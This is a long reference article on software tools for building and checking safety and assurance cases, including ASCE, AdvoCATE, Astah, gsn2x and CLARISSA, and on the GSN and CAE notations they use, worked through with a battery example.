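# Software tools for building assurance cases: ASCE, AdvoCATE, D-Case and others

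## Assurance cases, their notations and the work software does

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a requirement such as safety or security in a particular use and setting. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The argument starts from one broad claim, for instance that a system is acceptably safe to operate, and breaks it into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence such as a test report or hazard analysis. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra write that safety justifications tended to be implicit, and a system that complied with accepted practice counted as safe enough. That works for technologies with a long track record, but for fast-moving ones they prefer explicit claims, which leave engineers free to reach the same goal by different means.

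Assurance cases are usually written for regulators. According to Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, certification increasingly requires a safety case in aviation, nuclear power, rail, defence and medical devices. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 also requires one. The general international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, sets minimum requirements for structure and contents: a top-level claim, systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. It sets no requirements for the quality of those contents, so a case with a poor argument can conform.

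Assurance cases are hard to maintain by hand, first because of their size. Denney and Pai, who develop an assurance case tool at NASA's Ames Research Center, cite a preliminary safety case for airport surface surveillance that ran to about 200 pages. In another project, a single end-to-end slice of the case for an unmanned aircraft contained over 500 elements. Such a document contains both the argument and its context, such as the hazard analysis, and the two must be consistent.

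The parts of an assurance case also have to stay consistent with one another over the system's life. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, notes that regulations change, new safety evidence arrives and the design changes. Each time, engineers have to return to the original argument and work out what the change affects. If a project replaces a component, somebody has to find every claim that relied on the old component's analysis, which means reading through the whole document if the case is written as a long text.

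### The Goal Structuring Notation

Most tools draw arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its reference definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for people who work in system safety. A GSN diagram consists of text boxes joined by arrows. A goal is a claim, a strategy describes how a set of subgoals adds up to the goal above them, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. Context, assumption and justification boxes hold information readers need to interpret the rest. "SupportedBy" arrows run down from a goal or strategy to whatever supports it, and "InContextOf" arrows attach the context. The arrows may not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

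Denney and Pai give a small example about a lithium polymer battery. The top goal, G1, is that failures of the battery system are acceptably tolerated, in the context of an analysis of how the battery can fail. Two strategies support it. Strategy S1 argues over the failure modes that the analysis identified, and leads to two subgoals. The first, G2, is that short circuits are eliminated, which the short circuit analysis (evidence E1) supports. The second, G3, is that thermal runaway, a self-feeding overheating of the battery packs, is acceptably mitigated, but nothing supports it yet. Strategy S2 argues from redundancy, because there is a spare battery. It relies on assumption A1, that the spare fails independently of the primary, and has no subgoals or evidence yet.

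GSN marks unfinished places with a hollow diamond, so G3 and S2 each carry one. Where two strategies stand under one goal, SCSC treats both lines of argument as necessary, so G1 lacks full support until engineers complete them. Readers can see all this from the shape of the diagram, but they can't tell from it whether the short circuit analysis is competent or whether the two batteries really do fail independently. GSN defines an assumption as a statement that its author has deliberately left unsupported. The standard states explicitly that putting an argument into GSN does not establish its truth. The benefit is that readers can see the author's reasons and challenge them.

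### CAE and SACM

The other common notation is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. Adelard's short guide, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". An argument node explains the approach to supporting the claim, and is optional where the approach is obvious to the intended readers. An evidence node refers to a report or other document. In CAE the three battery goals would become claims, S1 an argument node and E1 evidence. The failure analysis, which GSN puts in a separate context box, could go into the text of the top claim.

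Both notations descend from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument. Toulmin distinguished the claim, the facts offered for it (the grounds), the general rule linking the facts to the claim (the warrant), and the reason to trust that rule (the backing). Bishop and colleagues match CAE's evidence to the grounds, and its argument node to the warrant and backing together. CAE differs only modestly from GSN in practice. The British Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees, which are close relatives of CAE diagrams, as a simplified version of GSN.

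The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, published by the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, defines the kinds of object that an assurance case file may contain and how they may relate. A tool that stores its cases in SACM's terms should be able to exchange them with another tool, whichever notation appears on the screen. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) supplies mappings to SACM from both GSN and CAE. SACM covers three kinds of content: the argument, the artifacts that serve as evidence, and the terminology that claims use. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues explain in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) that SACM also treats the link between two claims as an assertion, so an author can argue for or against a step of reasoning as well as a claim. The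 first version dates from January 2013. The version in force is 2.3, from October 2023, and OMG published a beta of 2.4 in September 2026.

### Patterns, modules and defeaters

An argument pattern is a reusable argument with blanks. Strategy S1 in the battery example would make a simple one, claiming for each failure mode in the analysis that {failure mode} is eliminated or acceptably mitigated. GSN has symbols for repeated branches, optional branches, choices among branches and text still to be filled in. A pattern should come with a written description of its intent, when it applies and the work that remains after using it. This description is meant for people, because software can fill in the blanks correctly even when the pattern doesn't suit the system.

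Modules let several authors divide up a large case. A battery supplier could write a module and declare goal G1 public. The aircraft manufacturer could then cite G1 from its own module through an "away goal", a box that repeats the supplier's claim and names the module it comes from. By citing G1, the manufacturer also asserts that the supplier's context and assumptions are consistent with its own. A program can confirm that the cited goal exists and is public, but an engineer has to check whether the supplier tested the battery at the temperatures the aircraft will meet.

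A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Version 3 of the GSN standard added a dashed "challenges" arrow for defeaters, and a cross for anything that a challenge has defeated. SCSC warns that it is easy to challenge sound evidence when the fault lies in how the argument uses it. For example, if the short circuit analysis was correct but dealt with an earlier circuit board, the challenge belongs on the arrow between G2 and E1 rather than on the analysis itself.

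### Four jobs for software

Software can draw and store an argument, generate parts of it, check it, and measure it. Drawing and storing is the basic service. Each box in the diagram holds a short summary, and the program links it to the report, requirement or model behind it. At this level, authors still write every claim and, in many tools, copy and paste their argument patterns.

A program generates an argument by combining a pattern with data. Given the battery pattern and a table of ten failure modes, it would produce ten goals. It could also run again when the table changed, which deals with part of the maintenance problem. NASA's AdvoCATE works from patterns in this way, while Resolute generates arguments from a model of the system's architecture. If the hazard analysis missed a failure mode, the generated argument will not cover it either.

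Denney and Pai distinguish two kinds of checking. Property verification checks the argument's structure, and software can do it. For example, it can check that the diagram has no cycles, that every path from a claim ends in evidence, or that a certain type of claim has at least two independent forms of support. Argument validation means looking for fallacies, irrelevant evidence, gaps in knowledge and counter-evidence. Tools can record that work, but it depends on people who understand the system. The battery diagram would fail a structural check for completeness at G3 and S2, but it would pass if somebody attached an irrelevant report in each place.

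Metrics summarise the state of a case as numbers, such as its size or the share of claims that still lack support. They help a project decide whether a case is far enough along for a design review. They need careful reading even in the small battery example, where one of the three goals is marked undeveloped. A count of goals gives one third, which leaves out the undeveloped strategy S2. Some methods also calculate a degree of confidence in the top claim, using probabilities or related measures of belief. The calculation is mechanical, but people often have to supply the beliefs that go into it.

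### What "formal" can mean

Descriptions of these tools use the word "formal" in at least three ways, and a tool may be formal in one of them only.

An assurance case notation can have a defined syntax, with exact rules for which boxes and arrows may go together. In GSN, a strategy may lead to a goal but never directly to a solution, and an editor can block the forbidden arrow. The text in the boxes is still ordinary English, so a diagram can satisfy every rule even if its sentences are false.

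It can also mean that the claims themselves are written in logic. One claim that would translate well, from Bishop and colleagues, is that if any two sensed temperatures exceed the trip limit, the output signal is set to "trip". Software can check such claims for contradictions or test whether the subclaims imply the claim above them. The editor SafeEd, for example, translated GSN arguments into a logic and checked their consistency with an automated reasoner. Goal G1 is harder to translate because someone would first have to define "acceptably tolerated" in numbers.

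The evidence can also be a mathematical proof, for instance that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can support a claim in plain English, alongside a test report. D-Case and Isabelle/SACM connect assurance cases to proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. Foster and colleagues hold that even with such tools a whole case can never be fully formal, because a proof is about a model of the system and people have to judge informally whether the model is right. Ordinary practice has been much less formal than these tools allow. In 2004, Bishop and colleagues called the cases they assessed and built for clients "fairly informal", in both language and claims.

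### From the Safety Argument Manager to the present

The first software of this kind was perhaps the Safety Argument Manager (SAM), which came out of research projects at the University of York in the early 1990s. The researchers first applied Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety cases. Their industrial partners, including Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace, needed to present the reasoning at several levels of detail, so the team developed GSN by combining Toulmin's ideas with goal hierarchies from requirements engineering. SAM could edit GSN diagrams and included fault tree analysis, a method of tracing how component failures combine into a system failure.

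*The Goal Structuring Notation*, the University of York's account of the impact of its own research, describes how GSN was extended as its users met new problems. Patterns were added in 1997. Work on modules began in 2000, after QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked for a way to certify avionics built from interchangeable parts. Adelard's commercial editor ASCE supported GSN by the late 1990s, and several other tools appeared around 2011, including AdvoCATE, Japan's D-Case and the American CertWare. The first GSN standard was published in November 2011. York also cites an estimate by Adelard that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN.

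In their systematic survey, *Two Decades of Assurance Case Tools*, Maksimov, Fung and colleagues (2018) found 46 tools, nine of which had too little documentation to assess. Thirty-two of the other 37 supported GSN. They graded each tool on six functions from publications and websites, without hands-on trials, so a poor grade may reflect poor documentation. Of the tools graded, 68% had no support for collaboration, 57% had none for reporting and 19% had none for assessing an argument. Only Resolute and ENTRUST received a strong grade for creating cases. Both generated cases from system models, which tied them to particular modelling languages. In a follow-up, Maksimov, Kokaly and Chechik (2020) examined the assessment features of ten tools in more detail.

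A more recent list, SCSC's *Tools*, is much shorter. Last updated in May 2025, it has eight entries for software that supports GSN, including ASCE and gsn2x. The latter is a small open-source program that turns a text file into a diagram. SCSC does not present the list as complete, and it takes most of the descriptions from the suppliers' websites and marketing material.

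## ASCE, Astah and the open-source GSN editors

The Assurance and Safety Case Environment (ASCE) is Adelard's commercial Windows program for writing, reviewing and maintaining assurance cases. It is built around a general editor for boxes and links, with schemas that define each notation and plugins that add functions. The latest release listed in Adelard's *News* is version 5.1, from October 2022, though Adelard has updated at least one schema since then.

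### Schemas and plugins

A schema defines the types of box in a notation, the links allowed between them and the properties each box can have. Adelard supplies schemas for CAE, GSN version 3, bow ties and fault trees. A bow tie is a risk diagram with a hazardous event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on one side, its consequences on the other, and controls in between. A team could therefore keep the battery's fault tree in the same program as its safety argument.

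How much ASCE can calculate depends on the notation. Emmet and Guerra (2005), in *Application of a Commercial Assurance Case Tool to Support Software Certification Services*, mention algorithms that pass information through a fault tree. These algorithms work because fault-tree symbols have exact logical meanings, whereas the boxes in a CAE or GSN diagram contain English sentences.

Users can write their own ASCE plugins. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) describes the plugins of the time as XML files that combined settings, a form for the user and a script. It also presents a plugin that helps users break claims down with CAE Blocks, five standard steps drawn from a review of real cases in defence, medicine, finance and nuclear power. Decomposition splits a claim into claims about parts. Substitution moves to a claim about something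 equivalent, and concretion replaces a vague term with a precise one. Calculation derives a value from other values, and evidence incorporation attaches a result to the claim it directly supports.

Each block also has a side-warrant, a statement of why the subclaims are enough. For the decomposition of an object X with property P, it reads:

(X = X1 + X2 + … + Xn) ∧ (P(X1) ∧ P(X2) ∧ … ∧ P(Xn) ⇒ P(X))

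In words, X consists of the listed parts, and if every part has the property, so does the whole. The author fills in a form, and the plugin writes the subclaims and the side-warrant, which the author can then edit. The plugin writes them even when the property doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole. For example, each of two batteries may be light enough for an aircraft while the pair is too heavy.

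### Rule checks, narrative and status

ASCE checks a diagram's structure against the rules of its notation. Netkachova and colleagues list the rules that their plugin applies to CAE. Claims connect only to argument nodes, an argument needs at least one subclaim or item of evidence beneath it, nothing may support an evidence node, and each claim may have only one argument. The battery example would break the last rule because strategies S1 and S2 both support G1. The author would have to combine them into a single argument.

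Most of the detail in an ASCE case is in the narrative, a field of formatted text behind each box that can hold images, tables and links. Authors can type the narrative or import it through a Dynamic Narrative Region (DNR), which pulls a passage, table or section out of a source document. As Emmet and Guerra explain, ASCE stores a checksum, a short code computed from the imported content. When somebody later validates the case, ASCE recomputes the checksum from the source, and a different result means that the source has changed.

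Suppose someone revises the short circuit analysis for the battery. ASCE flags the DNR under evidence E1, and an impact analysis plugin can follow the links upwards to list G2 and G1 as claims that rely on it. The current version also shows the user a summary of the changes and lets them choose which to accept. This handles much of the clerical work of maintaining a case, but an engineer still has to read the new analysis, because a corrected spelling and a newly discovered fault both change the checksum. The method protects only the passages that authors have imported. Emmet and Guerra recommend DNRs for critical evidence and treat ordinary file links as a weaker form of control.

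ASCE can use traffic-light colours on the boxes to show how far a case has progressed. Authors can also assign strengths to links to show reviewers which steps matter most. Both features usefully direct attention, but they display judgements without testing them. The same applies to ASCE's user views, which show part of a case to a particular audience. Authors choose the contents of these views by hand, while AdvoCATE can generate a view from a query.

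### Defeaters and modules

Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3* introduced ASCAD 2.0, a CAE schema with separate nodes for defeaters and comments. The schema, which shares its name with Adelard's safety case manual, has since reached version 2.1. A reviewer who doubts, for example, that two batteries fail independently can attach a defeater to the relevant claim and explain why. The author then changes the case or disputes the challenge, records the response in the defeater's narrative and marks the defeater as addressed. ASCE doesn't check whether the response is adequate. It can hide addressed defeaters, but it keeps them in the file for later reviewers.

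In GSN cases, ASCE uses the standard's "challenges" link and its marks for defeated elements. Version 5.1 supports the standard's extensions for patterns, confidence arguments and defeaters at no extra cost. Modules require the Modular GSN plugin, which Adelard sells separately. The plugin manages the references between modules and updates the architecture view, a diagram of how the modules depend on one another. With it, the aircraft manufacturer would not have to redraw its links by hand each time the battery supplier reorganised its module.

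### Who uses ASCE

Adelard calls ASCE the "most widely adopted commercial software" for safety and assurance cases, for example in *ASCE 5 Extensibility API is now available*, its 2024 announcement of a guide to writing plugins and schemas. The announcement gives no user numbers. Adelard's datasheet for version 5.1, *ASCE*, lists defence, transport, housing, nuclear energy and medical devices as sectors where organisations use it.

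ASCE's best-documented user is the British military. Adelard announced in 2019 that Defence Equipment and Support, the Ministry of Defence's procurement body, had renewed for three years its contract to use ASCE in its air and weapons centres. Find Tender's public contract notice *ASCE Support* records a further award on 22 July 2025 to NCC Group Security Services, which trades as Adelard. There was one tender, and the notice refers to the operability of "all the affected aircraft platforms". Outside defence, the housing association Gentoo evaluated ASCE in 2024 while preparing a pilot safety case for a high-rise building, after the Building Safety Act 2022 created new duties for landlords.

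Companies can buy an ASCE licence for one computer or a floating licence that a pool of users shares. Academic researchers have been able to use ASCE for free, and reviewers can use a read-only viewer.

### CLARISSA: from a diagram to logic rules

CLARISSA is a research toolchain that adds automated reasoning to ASCE. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it through its Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme. The team came from Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and two universities. CLARISSA uses a stricter form of CAE, which Bloomfield and Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In many assurance arguments, the subclaims make the main claim more likely without guaranteeing it. *Assurance 2.0* calls for steps where the claim must be true if the subclaims are, with any further condition put into a side claim. It also calls for an active search for defeaters,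 to guard against confirmation bias.

Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *CLARISSA*, a conference paper from October 2023, describe how the method weighs evidence. One measure compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

If a clean short circuit analysis is three times as likely for a sound battery as for a faulty one, the measure is log 3. If the analysis would come out clean either way, the measure is log 1, or zero, and the evidence is worthless however thorough it looks. To estimate confidence in a higher-level claim, the team prefers to add up the doubts about the claims that support it, which is deliberately cautious. With doubts of 2% and 5% about two subclaims and 1% about the side claim, the doubt about the claim above them is 8%. The probabilities are people's own estimates, and the team's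 stated purpose is to guide effort towards weak areas rather than to deliver a verdict.

The reasoning itself has to be translated, which starts with a user recording the object, property and environment in each claim, according to Salazar, Gupta and colleagues (2024) in *Automating semantic analysis of system assurance cases using goal directed ASP*. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software and the property is "fit for purpose". A language model can suggest these entries. Bloomfield (2024), in *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, put the accuracy of such translations at about 96% on anonymised claims from actual cases. At that rate, a case with 500 claims would have around 20 faulty entries.

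An ASCE plugin then exports the case as a logic program. Evidence becomes facts, and each argument becomes a rule that derives a claim from its subclaims. Defeaters become constraints that block the claims they challenge. A program called s(CASP) works down from the top claim, looking for rules and facts that prove it. If it succeeds, it displays the chain of reasoning. If it fails, the user can run the negated claim to get an explanation, such as an unresolved defeater.

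s(CASP) can also detect contradictions and omissions, provided that somebody has written down what counts as one. The team's examples include a rule that a system can't both have "no vulnerabilities" and have "residual security risks". Other rules list the properties that a certain kind of claim requires, or pick out reusable sub-arguments ("theories", in Assurance 2.0) that conflict with one another. In the battery case, one claim might state that the batteries are independent and another that they share a cooling system. s(CASP) would report a conflict only if an engineer had thought to write a rule about shared cooling.

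The published example is an assurance case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, on surveillance flights inside a fixed boundary. One of the team's rules required every assessment of the system to be complete, and s(CASP) reported that the security assessment was incomplete. The team also showed how the program would report that nobody had established that the software was "innocuous", meaning free of unacceptable side effects. These demonstrations show what kinds of fault the reasoner can find, but not how many it would miss or how it compares with a careful human reviewer. Salazar and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases in avionics and nuclear power.

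A more basic limit is that s(CASP) takes the step from subclaims to claim as given, because each argument becomes a rule. It can prove that G1 follows from what the author entered, but it can't detect that the author's rule is wrong. Varadarajan and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. In listing ASCE's checks, they say it "ensures" that subclaims entail the claims above them, but elsewhere they leave it to human evaluators to attest that each step is justified. The second description fits the mechanism better.

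Adelard has since applied Assurance 2.0 to HARDENS, a demonstration reactor trip system, in work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A research tool called the Synthesis Assistant generates possible cases from a top claim, a description of the system and a library of theories. Bloomfield found that ten generic theories could explain the core of the HARDENS case. The study did not test CLARISSA's export to logic or its confidence calculations. Adelard's current product page lists the Assurance 2.0 schema and structural checks among ASCE's features, but not s(CASP).

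### OntoGSN

A separate project makes ASCE files searchable without changing ASCE. In *OntoGSN*, Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) went through the GSN standard sentence by sentence and turned it into an ontology, a machine-readable set of 58 rules and 468 definitions and similar statements. A parser converts ASCE files into this form and back.

Users can then query the case like a database to find which bottom-level goals have no solution, which solutions are more than 180 days old, or which goals a given defeater affects. Some conclusions also follow automatically from the rules. For example, if someone marks assumption A1 in the battery example as invalid, strategy S2, which relies on it, becomes invalid too. Marking A1 as valid doesn't make S2 valid, because an argument can still be flawed when its assumption holds.

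Momcilovic and colleagues criticise ASCE and AdvoCATE because they are closed-source and users can't easily see what the built-in checks cover. OntoGSN's rules are public, under a Creative Commons licence. But OntoGSN doesn't check whether the statements in the boxes make sense, and some of its queries only match particular words. A search for defeaters that contain "jailbreak" would miss one about "bypassing the safety filter".

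### Astah and NOR-STA

SCSC reports that Astah's standalone GSN editor is being discontinued, though GSN remains in Astah System Safety, a broader modelling tool. The main attraction of Astah System Safety is its link to SysML, a standard language for diagrams of a system's requirements and structure. According to Astah's *Ensure System Safety with GSN*, users can convert a SysML requirement into a goal and keep the two synchronised in both directions. If a designer lowered the battery's maximum temperature in the requirement, the goal would change too, but the evidence under it would stay the same. Someone would have to notice that the old tests no longer covered the new limit.

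Astah's stated compliance is with version 1.0 of the GSN standard, which predates the notation for defeaters. A team that wants to record defeaters in GSN therefore needs another tool. Astah supports modules and can import and export SACM files. Some of its structural checks are done with scripts, and the sample scripts include ones that count the goals or test whether a goal has solutions.

Argevide's NOR-STA is a web application in which teams write an argument, link it to evidence in systems such as SharePoint or Jira, and record their assessment of the argument. It uses its own argument model, which it maps to GSN. SCSC lists version 7.9, from October 2022, as supporting core GSN and partially supporting modules and patterns.

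### gsn2x and the older open-source editors

The text files that gsn2x turns into diagrams are in YAML, a simple format of names and indented values. The battery example looks like this:

```
G1:
  text: Battery failures are acceptably tolerated
  supportedBy: [S1, S2]
  inContextOf: [C1]
C1:
  text: Analysis of how the battery can fail
S1:
  text: Argument over identified failure modes
  supportedBy: [G2, G3]
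S2:
  text: Argument from redundancy
  inContextOf: [A1]
  undeveloped: true
A1:
  text: The spare fails independently of the primary
G2:
  text: Short circuits are eliminated
  supportedBy: [Sn1]
G3:
  text: Thermal runaway is acceptably mitigated
  undeveloped: true
Sn1:
  text: Short circuit analysis
```

The prefix of each name gives the type of box, so evidence E1 is now Sn1, a solution. The command "gsn2x battery.yaml" produces an image file with G1 at the top, the two strategies below it, then G2 and G3, and the solution at the bottom. The context and the assumption appear beside the boxes that cite them. Because the source is plain text, engineers can keep it with their code, compare versions line by line and run the checks automatically after every change.

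gsn2x's *Basic usage* lists about 30 checks. If the author deleted the "undeveloped" line under G3, the program would warn that G3 had no support. It would also reject a link to a missing box or a circular argument. An option for statistics would count eight boxes here, three of them goals, but it has no line for undeveloped ones, which is the figure a project manager would probably want first.

The main gap in *gsn2x* is its support for argument patterns. It partly supports modules, but it lacks module interfaces and contracts between modules, and authors can't keep an element private to its module. SCSC's 2025 entry also lists confidence arguments and defeaters as missing, but the program now supports confidence arguments fully and defeaters partly. The developer had received requests at SCSC's 2025 meeting in York to support more of the standard. The project's repository offers ready-made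 versions for Windows, Linux and macOS under the permissive MIT licence.

The other open-source editors look much less active. SCSC found no sign that D-Case Editor, part of the Japanese D-Case work, has been updated since 2011. SCSC's incomplete list omits CertWare and ACEdit, and there is no clear evidence that anyone still maintains either. Momcilovic and colleagues mention CertWare as a possible future integration, but they cite a 2011 paper for it.

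AutoFOCUS3, a modelling tool from the German research institute fortiss, is also missing from the list, and its current state is uncertain. fortiss' *ExplicitCase Assurance Case Editor* documents its GSN editor without a date or release number. The editor supports modules and prevents circular arguments. It is also stricter than GSN itself, requiring a strategy between any two connected goals. This rule is meant to make authors explain how they broke a goal into parts, but the editor can't check whether a strategy contains a real explanation or was filled in only to satisfy the rule.

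## How AdvoCATE generates, queries and measures arguments

AdvoCATE, the Assurance Case Automation Toolset, is NASA software that partly automates building assurance cases. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai develop it at the Ames Research Center, where they also write safety cases for unmanned aircraft. Denney says in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* that such cases are "a lot of work" and that the tool "makes our own jobs easier". Users can draw GSN diagrams by hand, as in ASCE or Astah, but AdvoCATE can also generate an argument from tables, search it, test its structure and count its parts.

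### Labelled graphs with ordinary sentences

These functions rest on a mathematical definition. Denney and Pai define an argument as a triple ⟨N, l, →⟩. N is the set of nodes (the boxes in the diagram), and → is the set of arrows between them. The labels l give each node a type, a description, a development status and optional metadata. The arrows must form one or more trees, with no loops and no node that has two parents. There are five further rules:

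- The top node of each tree is a goal.
- Arrows start only from goals and strategies.
- A goal cannot lead directly to another goal.
- A strategy cannot lead to another strategy, or directly to evidence.
- Only goals and strategies can have the status "to be developed".

The description can be any text. Denney and Pai formalise the graph so that software can work on it, and they complain that other researchers have confused this with writing the claims themselves in logic.

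Metadata lets users search an argument partly by its meaning. A user can define an attribute such as risk, with a severity and a likelihood, and attach it to a goal. AdvoCATE can then find every goal with a catastrophic risk, if users have tagged them all correctly.

AdvoCATE checks the structure of a diagram each time the user saves it. Users can set each check to produce an error or a warning, or switch it off. Denney and Pai treat loops, duplicate identifiers and multiple top goals as errors. They suggest only warnings for direct links between goals and for nodes with two parents, which working engineers often use. In the battery example, using the short circuit analysis as evidence for both G2 and G3 would give it two parents. Patterns may contain loops, so the loop check doesn't apply to them.

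### From a hazard table to an argument

Denney and Pai's main example is the Swift, an unmanned aircraft developed at Ames. Its hazard table lists what could go wrong, the causes, mitigations and resulting safety requirements. One entry, "Loss of Bank A", comes under the failure of a flight-critical system and has two causes, electrical overload and mechanical decoupling.

The pattern for this table starts with the goal "Hazard {h1} is mitigated". One strategy below it argues over lower-level hazards and loops back to the same goal, so the argument can go as deep as the table. A second strategy argues over the causes and modes of the hazard and leads to a goal that each one is managed. A third argues from a mitigation and leads to a goal that a safety requirement holds.

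AdvoCATE fills in the pattern from a second table, the P-table, whose columns correspond to the blanks. Each row describes one path through the pattern. It also gives a join point, the place in the growing argument where the new piece belongs. Put into words, the rows for Loss of Bank A are:

| Join point | What the row adds |
|---|---|
| Flight-critical system failure | Hazard: loss of Bank A. Mitigation: redundancy. Requirement: two of each flight-critical system |
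| Loss of Bank A | Electrical overload |
| Loss of Bank A | Mechanical decoupling |
| Electrical overload | Mitigation: wire sizing. Requirement: wires can carry the rated load plus a margin |
| Mechanical decoupling | Mitigation: fastener design. Requirement: all fasteners have locking mechanisms |
| Mechanical decoupling | Mitigation: pre-flight checks. Requirement: the checklist covers the fasteners |

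AdvoCATE works through the rows in order. For the fourth row, it creates a strategy, which argues from wire sizing, and a goal, which states that the wiring requirement holds. It then attaches both beneath the goal about electrical overload.

Generation can expose a gap in the data. The same excerpt lists a switch that sticks open but gives no mitigation, so the generated argument ends with an unsupported goal that this failure is managed. But generation can't correct the data, and the published example contains two apparent slips. The requirement for locking fasteners is RF.166 in the hazard table but RG.166 in the P-table, and the generated goal uses RG.166. The hazard table lists mechanical decoupling as a cause, but it appears in the generated argument as a "hazard mode".

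A second pattern starts where the first one stops, with the goal that a safety requirement holds, and breaks this goal down into lower-level requirements, verification methods and test results. Together the two patterns connect hazards to evidence. In the largest use that Denney and Pai describe, colleagues at Ames generated an argument of well over 2,000 nodes from more than 500 requirements for a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft.

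That shows that the method works at scale. Denney and Pai hypothesise that it also saves time and effort, but they report no timings or comparison with manual work. They expect a pattern to be easier to write and review than the much larger argument it produces, but somebody has to design a suitable pattern and a mapping for each new kind of table.

A team using AdvoCATE can regenerate an argument when its table changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), which presents a competing tool, states that AdvoCATE allows no maintenance of a case, which seems too strong. In 2020, however, AdvoCATE still could not update a case with information from a mission in progress, and its developers listed this as a feature they wanted to add.

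Language models can also generate arguments, but without a pattern that fixes the links in advance. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared cases generated by GPT-4o with human originals. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on the links between boxes was 0.18 for one collection and 0.50 for another. These scores are rough, because the comparison first had to pair up boxes whose wording was often very different, and some of the disagreement may come from bad pairings.

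### How AutoCert's proofs become arguments

AdvoCATE can also build arguments from the output of AutoCert, a program that analyses source code. AutoCert works out statements that must hold at particular points in the code. It uses them to derive verification conditions, which are logical formulas that establish a requirement if they are all true. It then passes the formulas to automated theorem provers.

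The usual way to put such a result into an assurance case is to attach the proof as a single piece of evidence. Denney and Pai, in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, object that this gives reviewers little basis for deciding whether the tool's output is trustworthy or relevant. They prefer to make the tool's reasoning part of the argument.

The example goal, from the Swift's autopilot case, is that the software controlling the ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft) is correct. The user chooses "Formalize" from a menu and enters a version of the claim in AutoCert's language. AdvoCATE places this formal claim under the English one, next to goals stating that the translation is valid. The user then chooses "Verify By", which runs AutoCert on the code.

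AdvoCATE converts the results into a P-table and fills in a pattern that follows AutoCert's method. The first step splits the formal claim into two verification conditions and a further property about the error in the aircraft's roll. Each condition has a proof beneath it, with the name of the prover and the relevant line of code as context. The next step splits the roll property again, and so on. If AutoCert can't break a property down, the pattern requires a person to inspect it.

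The result is easier to examine than a single box labelled "proof", and users can fold it into one box when they don't need the detail. The theorem prover can't establish that the formal claim means the same as the English one, so engineers have to support that goal by other means. The connection to AutoCert was also hard-coded, so adding another verification tool would take programming.

### Folding, searching and checking

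Generated arguments soon become too large to read on one screen. Denney and Pai divided one example, the assurance case for a ground-based detect-and-avoid system, into modules for detection, avoidance, hazards, the airspace and the phases of flight. The system uses ground radar to help drones keep clear of other aircraft. AdvoCATE can produce an overview of the modules from the references between them and warn users when the overview is out of date.

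AdvoCATE can also fold a branch into a single node. If anything inside is undeveloped, the folded node counts as undeveloped, so folding doesn't hide unfinished work.

To find particular claims, users write queries in the AdvoCATE Query Language. This one finds the goals tagged with a regulation, along with everything beneath them:

```
isGoal & hasAttribute(regulation) |
isBelow(isGoal & hasAttribute(regulation))
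```

Denney and Pai ran the query on the part of the Swift case about the nose pitching down unexpectedly during landing. It returned two branches, one about the rate of descent and one about airspeed, neither of which had complete support. Adding the number of the US regulation on approach speeds narrowed the result to the airspeed branch. Such a query can save an assessor a long search, but it misses untagged regulatory claims. In the version Denney and Pai describe, each query also covered only one argument, which is a drawback for a case split into modules.

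An extension of the same language tests properties of the whole argument, such as whether every goal eventually leads to evidence. The Swift fragment failed this test, and AdvoCATE listed the goals responsible. In the battery example, G3 would fail because it has nothing beneath it.

Denney and Pai's formula can pass an incomplete argument because it only requires each goal to have at least one fully supported branch. Suppose an engineer finished the argument about thermal runaway but left strategy S2, on the spare battery, empty. G1 would still pass because the branch under S1 was complete, even though GSN treats both strategies as necessary. Catching this omission would require a stricter formula.

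### Metrics and the problem of measurement

Users can define their own metrics too. Denney and Pai give this example:

```
developedClaimRatio = #(isGoal & isTBD) / #isGoal
```

The symbol # means "number of", and isTBD selects nodes still to be developed. Despite its name, the metric gives the share of undeveloped claims. For the battery example it gives 1/3, the same as a simple count of goals, and G1 counts as developed although part of its support is missing.

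The name "coverage" could cause confusion, because an earlier description of the tool, *AdvoCATE* by Denney, Pai and Pohl, used it for the opposite measure, the proportion of goals that were developed. Their fragment of the Swift case had 533 nodes, including 220 goals, of which 157 were developed. They reported coverage of 0.71, whereas the later formula would give 0.29 for the same argument. The single figure also doesn't show how uneven the fragment was. One of its three high-level requirements had 182 associated claims, and the other two had one each.

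Denney and colleagues introduced metrics partly in response to a 2011 paper by Wassyng and others, which criticised safety cases for lacking a basis for measurement. Without one, two assessors have no systematic way to reach the same verdict on a case. Denney and colleagues hoped metrics would provide a "transparent, quantitative foundation" for assessment, but added that interpreting the numbers requires a model, which they left for future work.

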